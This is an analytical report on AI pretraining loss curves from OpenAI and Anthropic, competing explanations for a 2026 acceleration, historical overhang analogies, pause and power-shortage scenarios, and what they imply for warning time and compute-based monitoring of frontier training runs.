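Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes, which teaches it to reason through problems, write code and act as an assistant.

Pretraining loss reflects only the first stage of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss using the example sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to each correct token, averaged over every token in a test text. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

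Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. At the rate used earlier, 15 index points for each tenfold rise in effective compute, those 22 points correspond to about a 30-fold rise, none of which appears in the loss. The loss curve can therefore show when pretraining improved, whereas benchmark scores combine gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning.

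### The record that OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. He released them partly so that AI companies could agree on shared safety standards. OpenAI tested the 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the correct token.

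| Model or level | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Loss fell unevenly between these points. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2.

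Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measured the change for METR by fitting two joined straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an internal OpenAI model. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR has since put the ratio at between 4 and 10, depending on how one fits the trend.

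Along the steeper line, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months from the break to November 2026. At the old pace that would have taken more than five years, or between three and seven and a half years across METR's range of ratios. If the trend before 2026 is the right comparison, this discontinuity is far larger than any of the jumps in the worked examples.

But that trend was probably abnormally slow. The power law that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to Transformers implies that the loss above the irreducible floor shrinks by about 21% a year when effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. A loss that starts at 0.9 would then fall by 0.19 in the first year if the floor were zero, and by 0.11 if the floor were 0.4. OpenAI's 2026 pace is within this range, while its earlier pace was only about a fifth of the lower figure.

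This check is crude because the power law comes from far smaller models and different text, and the loss floor for OpenAI's code is unknown. It still suggests that the years of flat loss need explaining at least as much as the fall does.

### Two years of research arriving together

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers a single explanation for both halves of the curve. gw treats it as common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years. Around March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart, OpenAI finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the pretraining run behind GPT-6.2. That is long enough for another very large run, which outside estimates put at three to four months.

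On this account, OpenAI solved its training problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used chips it already had in several runs of increasing size, some of which may have overlapped. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat", without insisting that it happened, and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out.

The story combines the two opposite overhangs. Research that needed a working large run was an algorithmic overhang, and chips that the company could not use for such a run were a hardware overhang. Solving the training problems released both at once, so we cannot tell from the loss curve alone how much each contributed to the fall.

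OpenAI's own statements are consistent with this account. The news site tokenfeed reports that GPT-5.5, which is probably Spud, came at the end of a two-year research effort. At its launch, Pachocki called AI progress "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", which suggests that OpenAI had more in preparation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the next generation, describes a model that "brings together years of research and big bets across pre-training" and other areas. But companies often describe products this way, so these phrases are weak evidence. The Information's *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google’s Pretraining Prowess* points to a weakness specific to OpenAI, which would mean that the slow years were a problem for one company and not the whole field.

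GPT-4.5 was a larger run and it lowered the loss, so the claim that OpenAI could not enlarge its runs is too strong. A different account of why the company then went back to smaller models comes from the OpenAI researcher Łukasz Kaiser, in an interview summary reproduced on the blog *The Open Road* (2025). Kaiser reportedly said that larger pretraining runs still improved models, but that once ChatGPT became popular, OpenAI needed its chips to serve users and so concentrated on cheaper models with the same capability. He expected many more chips in 2026 and a return to very large models.

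On this account, software gains could have been in full use during the flat years. Suppose a company's algorithmic efficiency triples each year and it uses the whole gain to train each year's model with a third of the previous year's compute. A × T stays constant, and so does the loss, because the gains go into lower costs instead of better prediction. When the company returns to large runs, the loss falls sharply because T has risen, even if no unused software gains had built up.

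Both accounts could be partly true, since a company with training problems has another reason to favour small models. The backlog explanation is right only if some of the research was no use in runs of the size OpenAI was doing between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Brockman's description fits that, but it also fits research that took two years to finish.

### AI help, larger runs and better data

Some observers credit the fall to AI systems that help with research, but the timing counts against this as the main cause. A model released in February 2026 used methods that researchers had chosen months earlier, before most of the 100-fold growth in internal coding use that OpenAI reported for the first half of the year. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If AI-made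 discoveries had already produced the 2026 fall, he would probably have described that avalanche as under way. AI help may still have sped up the later models, from GPT-6 on.

A similar dispute concerns capability scores. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a forum thread still active in 2026, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's change to coding agents, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, because agents were not good enough in 2024. nostalgebraist suspects that each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. This argument is about reinforcement learning rather than pretraining, but it is a reason to be cautious about explaining a break at one company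 by something that affects every company.

A stronger rival explanation is that OpenAI's training runs got larger. According to the site estimates in the section on power, the largest site available to OpenAI grew 1.8-fold in October 2025. A run of three to four months that began there would have finished in early 2026, about when the loss began to fall. By June 2026 the largest site was due to have about 3.5 times the capacity of September 2025. On the same rough power law, a 3.5-fold rise in compute lowers a loss of 0.9 by 0.055 to 0.10, which is about half to five-sixths of the observed fall of 0.12. Software gains, both accumulated and new that year, would account for the rest.

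These figures are based on the assumption that OpenAI used its largest sites for pretraining, but it has not disclosed whether it did. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would answer much of the question.

Better training data could also have lowered the loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient over the period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment was far smaller than OpenAI's training runs, and its scores on easy benchmarks are noisy. But if the same holds at OpenAI, much of its software progress came from improvements that normally work in training runs of any size.

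Patel and Han refused to compare their models by loss on one fixed text, because the models had learned from different data. OpenAI's chart compares models this way. A model trained on more code predicts code better, even if it is no better at anything else. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous sources of gains. The philosopher Toby Ord has criticised the chart on these grounds and worries that its shape is an artefact of measurement.

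In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested part of this objection by measuring the loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a mixture of other material. All the texts dated from after the models' training. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice between them did not change the main result much, so code is a reasonable yardstick for those models. That is less certain for OpenAI, whose test code comes from its own codebase.

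Two technical worries remain. OpenAI says its test set is small, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for a change in the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokeniser cuts text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so a model of equal quality has a higher loss per token. This could explain some of the flatness after GPT-4. It would not explain a fall that began almost two years after GPT-4o, unless OpenAI changed the tokeniser again.

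### Anthropic's curve as a comparison

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026. The explanations can be compared against it, because they imply different curves for a company that had no such pause.

| Explanation of OpenAI's fall | What it implies for Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Research piled up during a pause | A steady fall with no break in 2026 |
| AI systems sped up research | A break at about the same time and of similar size |
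| Training runs grew faster | A break whenever Anthropic's own runs grew faster |
| Training data contained more code | A break only if Anthropic's test text resembles the added data |

The result lies between the first two rows. In an update to its analysis, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports METR's view that part of the difference comes from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies measured loss on different texts, so the levels and slopes aren't directly comparable.

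Anthropic's loss fell more steadily before 2026, which supports the idea that OpenAI had a problem of its own and counts against a general halt in pretraining progress during those years. Anthropic's decline also sped up in 2026, though less than OpenAI's, so both companies may have benefited from something they shared, such as AI help or faster growth in hardware. The curves can't be used to separate the two effects.

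Anthropic's capability scores are equally ambiguous. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of them in several ways and thinks the best reading is that the scores jumped when Anthropic moved to its Mythos models, because those are larger, and then rose moderately faster because Anthropic was using the models internally. A slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the later points well. METR had argued against a jump alone, and dprkay accepts that objection.

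### A fall in loss without a jump in capability

If OpenAI did release a stock of pretraining gains, one would expect its models' capabilities to jump as well. METR found no such jump at the corresponding time in the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own METR Capability Index. In a research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a possible explanation. Models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason step by step. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays the same, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between the two. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

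The earlier years fit it well. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for much of that time, so its progress came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan likewise reports that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the index with almost no change in loss.

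Among the open models Ivanov studied, index scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, a gain that came from outside pretraining. This was about 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. Ivanov is unsure whether this carries over to the leading closed models. At OpenAI before 2026, the share from outside pretraining must have been higher, because falls in loss contributed so little.

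A company that cannot enlarge its pretraining runs can therefore still give users steady progress by putting its effort into reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did. When larger runs become possible again, the gains from pretraining may replace some of the gains from reinforcement learning instead of adding to them, which would explain why the index is smooth. This episode does not resemble the standstill and jump that the extreme formula produces.

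### How far the episode resembles a power cap

The main difference is that OpenAI's compute was growing fourfold a year, far faster than a strict power cap would allow, so its researchers could run many more experiments during the flat years than before. They could also test promising methods in medium-sized runs, and they had GPT-4.5 as an example of what a larger run did. Even if a stock of research did build up in those conditions, that is poor evidence that one would build up when experiments are scarce.

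The cause of the pause also affects how well a company can prepare for its end. Training difficulties are a software problem, and nobody could know in advance when researchers would solve them. A company waiting for a power connection usually has a rough date to plan around, so it might build up a larger stock of software gains than OpenAI did and start its large runs sooner after the pause ends.

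The episode is more useful as evidence of how quickly stored gains are released. Even if gw is right, the gains from two years of research did not all arrive in one model. Loss fell in steps from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2 over about nine months, while OpenAI's sites were also growing in phases. That is close to what one would expect from a company that has to test its stored methods at each new size, and it is slower than the single-day jump in the worked examples. The fall was still faster than in earlier years. At 0.156 a year, a model at 0.76 would reach Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five to six months, compared with about three to four years at the old pace.

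OpenAI could make the case much more informative by publishing the training compute for each of the 13 models. The most useful comparison would be between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, because they reached about the same loss. If GPT-5.5 needed a tenth of the compute, OpenAI's pretraining software, including its data, had become about ten times as efficient between the two. The compute figures for the smaller models released in between would then show whether those models already had that gain in 2025, as Kaiser's account implies, or whether it appeared only when the training runs grew.

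## Comparisons with other technologies and with a pause in AI

Progress in other technologies has also stopped and restarted, so their histories offer a test of whether it tends to jump back to its old trend once an obstacle goes away. The broadest search for such jumps is AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023), which responded to the fear that a pause in AI would end in a sudden catch-up. It answers the question in its title with "No".

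### A search through several hundred graphs

AI Impacts searched its own 21 case studies of technological progress and the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, which mostly track a technology's average cost and output over time. It looked for graphs with a clear growth trend, then a pause, then growth fast enough to return to the trend. Something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, also had to have caused the pause, and the growth afterwards had to come from better inputs, meaning things the technology depends on, such as engines for cars or chips for AI.

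Only the land speed record had a pause with an outside cause followed by faster growth. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947 because the Second World War drew industry into other work. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet car broke the record. Speeds rose very quickly for two years, to slightly below the prewar trend, and then progress stopped again.

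For part of this period, the builders lacked an input rather than permission, so the case is more like a power shortage than a ban. After jet engines first went on wide sale, about five years passed before a jet car set a record. Few people put serious money into land speed records, and AI Impacts thinks the equivalent of the jet car might have come earlier, and growth might have been smoother, in a more important technology. An AI company would move much faster than these builders once it had power, but it would also try harder to find power elsewhere during the shortage.

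Progress in optical cables comes closest to the expected pattern, a pause followed by a full return to trend, but the pause had a technical cause. Most generations of cable needed one major design change, while the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger gain. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed as each design ran out of improvements, then sped up with the next. AI Impacts excludes both cases, and the same rule would exclude OpenAI's flat pretraining loss if training problems caused it. Still, the cables show how unused gains can build up, because a change that works only alongside two others brings no benefit until all three are ready.

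There is little evidence from restricted technologies. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods kept improving. AI Impacts found no usable data on production costs, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. However, the ban ended during the Great Depression, when lower incomes may also have reduced drinking.

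Nuclear power became cheaper to build in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Its advocates hope that looser rules would cut costs about tenfold. If potential savings had kept accumulating at the earlier rate, the cut would be about a millionfold, which nobody expects. The comparison is weak evidence, because the trend is based on four years of data and costs can't fall below the cost of materials. One reader objected that nuclear power has a stock of unused improvements, since engineers have designed several better generations of reactor that utilities have mostly not built. That reader expected growth under looser rules to be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, and faster afterwards.

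### Warships between the wars

Another reader proposed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as a comparison. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and its successors limited the size of the great powers' fleets. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the treaty stopped a developing arms race and cut spending on warships. Aircraft designers kept working, and the reader calculated that American aircraft carrier strength rose about eightfold during the Second World War.

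The researcher at AI Impacts found figures for total tonnage that seemed to show a jump for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. Naval Gazing's writer then convinced the researcher that the figures were unreliable. They mix warships with auxiliary ships and at some points seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. The war also raised naval budgets enormously, so even good figures could not isolate the effect of lifting the limits.

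The treaty years themselves are a better parallel. American designers found ways to get more performance from ships within the weight limits, and the navy used those ships straight away. This resembles software gains that work on existing hardware and so do not build up for later release.

### Other objections to the search

A commenter at AI Impacts argues that progress in most technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not AI developers pause. Another reader points out that deep learning researchers have often beaten the previous best results soon after better hardware let them try new algorithms. These are reasons to expect a larger jump in AI than in cables or reactors. But when hardware improves every year, such gains arrive steadily, so a jump would also require an interruption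 in that improvement.

A bigger weakness is that AI Impacts does not report how many of its graphs contained a pause with an outside cause. It writes that many pauses led to similar or slower growth. The lack of clear jumps would be strong evidence if thirty of those pauses had outside causes, but weak evidence if only three did.

### Catching up or carrying on

An AI Impacts essay on limits to training compute describes two simple models of progress after an interruption. In the first, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year interruption leaves a developer permanently two years behind. In the second, the developer returns to the curve it would have followed without the interruption. The essay places the truth somewhere between the two but does not specify where.

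The worked example of a two-year freeze is much closer to the second model. A year after the release, effective compute is about 570. It would have been 729 on the old trend, and 29 if growth had merely resumed at its old rate.

The example probably makes catching up look too easy, because in it a company moves straight to a run nine times as large. AI Impacts asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if trained in 2018. It would have been weaker partly because nobody then had the Chinchilla rule or the practice that comes from runs of intermediate size.

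Developers also lose resources outside the laboratory when their models stop improving. Better models bring in revenue, investors, researchers and data on how people use AI, which all help build the next model, so a developer whose progress stops gets less of each. AI Impacts therefore considers a full return to the old curve even less realistic.

One reader of that essay thought the opposite could happen. Companies with growing compute may neglect deep efficiency improvements that are hard to find, and a limit would push them to look. If some of the methods they found also worked in large runs, a company could end up ahead of its earlier trend. AI Impacts would be surprised if companies weren't already looking for such methods.

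### The dispute over pausing AI

Opponents of a pause argue that AI capabilities would jump when it ended, because chips would keep improving while developers waited. If performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it rises 16-fold in ten years, and developers could use all of that gain at once after the pause. The forum post *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that capabilities could rise "almost overnight", and by more after a longer pause. It adds that governments would foresee this and might therefore extend the pause or lift it very slowly. A similar argument applies to slow periods without a ban. Tech Policy Press' *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear* points out that computing power keeps getting cheaper during a plateau in AI progress.

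The size of the jump depends heavily on the assumptions. One defender of the argument estimated that effective compute would rise 32,000-fold after a three-year pause, from 64-fold better hardware, 64-fold better software and an eightfold rise in spending. If chips improved at Epoch AI's rate of 1.35-fold a year, hardware would contribute only about 2.5-fold. If software also tripled each year and spending still rose eightfold, the total would be about 530-fold, less than the 729-fold rise that the old trend in the worked example would have produced over the same three years.

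The August 2023 forum post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that a pause would slow nearly everything that AI progress depends on. Companies would order fewer chips, chipmakers would spend less on designing new ones, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the remaining work also has to happen in sequence, so it could take almost as long after the pause as without one. On this view, a pause would create little overhang, and developers would need a long time to use it.

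The post also discusses how fast developers would use up an overhang. If the last stretch before superhuman AI would take about two years without a pause, a pause would reduce the time safety researchers have with advanced models only if developers could then cover that stretch in months. According to the post, developers are unlikely to move that fast.

Critics replied that the post described the wrong kind of pause. They thought governments would probably limit only the largest training runs, while companies kept serving customers, buying chips and doing research. Chipmakers also have other customers, and their existing commitments would take years to unwind. One critic thought people would stay away from the field only if they expected a pause of five years or more.

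### A single missing input

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* concedes that a sharp rise would be much less surprising if a pause held back a single input, such as hardware production, while everything else continued at the same speed. A power shortage is close to that case, because electricity is scarce but investors still have money, and researchers and chip designers keep working. By the post's reasoning, a sharp rise is therefore more likely after a power shortage than after a full pause.

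The comparison changes if the pause covers only the largest training runs, because companies could still run as many experiments as before. The table applies the worked example to each case, assuming a two-year interruption, a return of training compute to its old trend afterward, and no AI help with research.

| | Full pause | Limit on the largest runs | Power shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | Stops | Continues at full speed | Slows for lack of experiments |
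| Rise in algorithmic efficiency | None | 9-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Jump if software gains work at any scale | 9-fold | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| Jump if software gains need equally large runs | 9-fold | 81-fold | 29-fold |
| What ends it | A government decision | A government decision | New power, site by site |

A power shortage falls between the two kinds of pause because electricity feeds both training runs and experiments.

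A power shortage would also end more slowly than a legal limit. When a limit on training runs ends, developers can move chips they already use for customers and experiments to a large run within days. After a power shortage, the owner of a new site may still have to buy and install the chips.

On the other hand, a power shortage is more likely to end than a ban. AI Impacts attributes the lack of past jumps partly to governments rarely lifting bans completely. In 1974, for example, scientists agreed to stop experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. They resumed a year later under strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban. A power shortage can end without a repeal, and every utility, developer and customer in a connection queue wants the power to arrive. Demand from data centres has already led companies to try to restart old nuclear plants.

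Local votes against data centres are an exception, because they are bans. AI Impacts cites a study of close state referendums, which found that about 40% of the resulting policies were still in force a century later. Where voters have blocked construction, the restriction may therefore outlast the power shortage.

### When a shortage lasts

The longer a shortage lasts, the weaker the assumption that money and staff will stay in place. AI Impacts argues that young technologies depend on hype, because investors pay for future success. A ban suggests that this success may not come. Venture capital can leave and return quickly, but people who have changed careers take longer to win back. A power shortage is less discouraging to investors than a ban, since customers still want more AI than companies can supply. But if models stopped improving for several years, investors could also come to doubt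 future success.

A power shortage could also reduce chip supply. A company that cannot run more chips has little reason to buy them, and AI is one of the largest markets for these chips. Chipmakers would then invest less, although they might spend a larger share of that investment on performance per watt because their customers would be short of power.

Lower spending would make the jump much smaller. In the worked example, training compute rises ninefold on release day. Two years of falling chip prices account for only about 1.8-fold of that, and higher spending accounts for the other fivefold. If the shortage had stopped spending from growing, training compute would rise 1.8-fold, and capability would rise by the same amount under the conventional formula or about 3.3-fold under the extreme one.

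A two-year shortage seems too short for most of this to happen, especially if companies know when their power will arrive. Chip rental prices support this so far, since they rose in early 2026, which rewards companies for having more chips. A five-year shortage without clear dates for new power would be much more like the full pause the post describes.

A shortage at a single company would hurt that company sooner. Its competitors would keep improving, and its researchers could leave for places with more compute. A company with one delayed campus and no rented chips is the most likely to have a large jump, but it is therefore also the most likely to lose the researchers who would prepare for it. It could partly make up for the loss by copying methods that competitors had already tested at scale. Its jump would then bring it closer to the leading models without producing capabilities that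 nobody had seen before.

### How much weight the analogies can bear

AI Impacts expects AI progress after a ban to resume at a similar or slower rate, and considers an overhang plausible but not the most likely outcome. Its evidence justifies initially assuming that a full return to the old trend is unlikely after a long interruption. The evidence is much less useful for predicting the effects of a short power shortage, because wars and bans changed demand, budgets and staff as well as inputs. In its essay on limits to training compute, AI Impacts doubts that a great analogue exists, since it would need something like training compute that grew steadily until an outside event stopped it.

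History therefore gives weak support to either side, and the size of a jump in AI has to be estimated from measurements of AI itself. Closer comparisons may exist. One reader suggested looking at cases where an important patent expired, making an input cheap enough for manufacturers to use far more of it. Such cases would show what happens when a single input suddenly becomes plentiful after the rest of an industry has carried on, but the search for this report did not cover them.

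## What it would mean for warning time

A power shortage could delay a dangerous AI capability and still leave people less time to react, because it can also shorten the warning time between the capability's first sign and its arrival.

### A year's shortage in numbers

METR's time horizon gives rough dates for both effects. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. Three more doublings would take 10.8 months and bring the horizon to 216 hours, or more than five working weeks. If a release of new power is worth three doublings, a single training run would deliver about 11 months of progress. If that run takes three and a half months, progress during it would be about three times as fast as usual.

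Three doublings is a large release. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold rise a year, and effective compute has grown roughly 13.5-fold a year. If that relation holds, three doublings require about ten times the effective compute, slightly more than the ninefold jump in hardware after the two-year freeze in the earlier example. A 1.43-fold expansion like OpenAI's at Abilene would equal about seven weeks of progress. Under the older and weaker relation that Whitfill and colleagues fitted, even the ninefold jump would amount to only about five months.

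Suppose a dangerous capability arrives at a horizon of 216 hours, and its first sign appears at 54 hours, when a model occasionally succeeds at the dangerous task. Both thresholds are invented. A one-year power shortage begins when the horizon is 27 hours, and the company starts its large run on the day the shortage ends.

| | No shortage | Shortage, models stop improving | Shortage, models improve at two fifths of the old pace |
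|---|---|---|---|
| First sign (54 hours) | Month 3.6 | Month 12 at the earliest | Month 9 |
| Dangerous capability (216 hours) | Month 10.8 | Month 15.5 | Month 15.5 |
| Warning time in months | 7.2 | 3.5 at most | 6.5 |

The shortage postpones the capability by 4.7 months whether models stop improving or improve at two fifths of the old pace. If they stop, warning time falls by at least half, because nobody finishes a model between 27 and 216 hours. If they improve at two fifths of the old pace, the first sign appears during the shortage and little warning time is lost. Above about 43% of the old pace, the shortage would lengthen the warning.

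The growth models imply a figure close to two fifths for a company that keeps replacing its chips on a fixed power supply, provided its software gains work in runs of the size it can carry out. The figures in the second column would hold only if nearly all of the gains depended on larger runs, which the training experiments suggest is unlikely.

### What the example leaves out

Time horizons are an imperfect measure of AI capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. Nobody knows whether the three doublings from 27 to 216 hours would be equally hard.

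The doubling time is more certain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that shift equals more than four months of progress, which is longer than the assumed training run.

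Results on METR's tasks also overstate what models do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. A jump of three doublings might therefore change little in work that depends on judgement. It would matter more for dangerous tasks whose success software can check, such as breaking into a computer system.

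Past scale-ups give some reason to doubt that one run would deliver so much. ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had not produced very large jumps. However, the companies behind those runs had been adding compute steadily and were not emerging from a shortage.

The example also stops at the end of the pretraining run. Reinforcement learning and safety tests follow, which gives the company more time and can leave the public with less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's loss curve, describes three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released by early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. In that situation, a company could already be using a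 capability when outsiders see the first sign of it. AI Impacts suggests that demonstrations of alarming capabilities could partly prepare society without a public release, but a company would have to choose to give them.

### Watching the power sites

Observers can often see a release coming a year or more ahead, because developers of large data centres announce energisation dates and apply for permits, and satellite images show when buildings and cooling equipment are in place. The announced dates do slip, however. Equipment also arrives gradually. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* predicts that an Nvidia system announced for 2027 will reach only a fraction of its eventual numbers in 2028 and most of them in 2029. If so, observers would have about a year between the first installations and the bulk of the new compute.

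Regulators have relied on this visibility. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that they can track pretraining by its use of compute and energy, then roughly predict a model's capability from scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to the size of the training run. Caputo warns that this method weakens as companies get more of their gains from other sources, such as letting models reason for longer before they answer.

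The method would also miss accumulated software gains that depend on scale. A satellite image can show that a campus allows runs nine times as large, but the jump in effective compute could be anywhere from 9-fold to 29-fold. That difference amounts to up to one and a half doublings of the horizon, or more than five months of progress.

A site's capacity is also a poor guide to the size of the runs inside it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that pushed the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations each, far less than outsiders had assumed. Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic rents, could do 10^26 operations in about ten days if its chips ran at 40% of peak speed. AI Impacts names 10^26 operations as a threshold above which runs are relatively easy to monitor, and expects monitoring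 at any fixed threshold to get harder as the world's compute grows. A rule that covered only runs above 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

The same disclosure weakens the argument for a power-driven jump. A company whose best models take ten days to train on one campus can train much larger ones on its existing hardware, so a power shortage would limit its experiments long before it limited the size of its final runs. This makes it harder for outsiders to get warning, because a large jump could occur without any visible change at the site.

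### Extrapolating from small runs

Developers can also get a warning from the small models they train before a large run. Pretraining loss follows scaling laws so closely that Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company could make this forecast before its new power arrived, which is earlier than it could test the large model itself.

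The forecast will underestimate progress if software gains grow with scale. Suppose a company tests a new method at a hundredth of full size, and the method's advantage grows with run size as fast as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. At full size, the method would be worth six times what the test showed, and the company would get about eight months more progress than it expected. For ordinary adjustments to the Transformer, the same test would be wrong by less than a month. Tests at several sizes would reveal a steadily growing advantage, but not one that begins only above the largest size tested.

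People can forecast a model's loss correctly and still not know what it will be able to do. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that he doesn't know which capabilities will come with the next falls in loss and that "we may not be testing for them today". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, wrote in a post reproduced on Don't Worry About the Vase that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

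Outsiders rarely see the small runs. In October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with unusually broad access to internal data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. This concern is legitimate, because a table showing which methods improve with scale would be among the most useful things a competitor could read. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, so an evaluator with inside access can pass on a warning without the data behind it.

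### Tests during a training run

A developer can also save a checkpoint partway through a run and test it. In the example, the release multiplies effective compute by about ten and the run lasts 107 days. If a checkpoint were as capable as a finished model trained with the same compute, the new model would match the old one after about 10 days, reach 54 hours on day 22 and reach 108 hours on day 49. Frequent tests would give 85 days (2.8 months) of warning, compared with 7.2 months on the ordinary trend.

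In practice the warning would be shorter. A checkpoint is usually weaker than a finished model trained with the same compute, because developers make smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of a run, and much of the improvement comes then. Gains that depend on scale would also arrive late. If a stored method helped only after the halfway point of the run, no test before day 53 would detect it.

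The larger gap is reinforcement learning, which normally starts after pretraining ends. Faisal gives figures from Kaplan's post for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To find out how capable a checkpoint could become, a developer has to give it some reinforcement learning, which takes compute and staff away from the main run.

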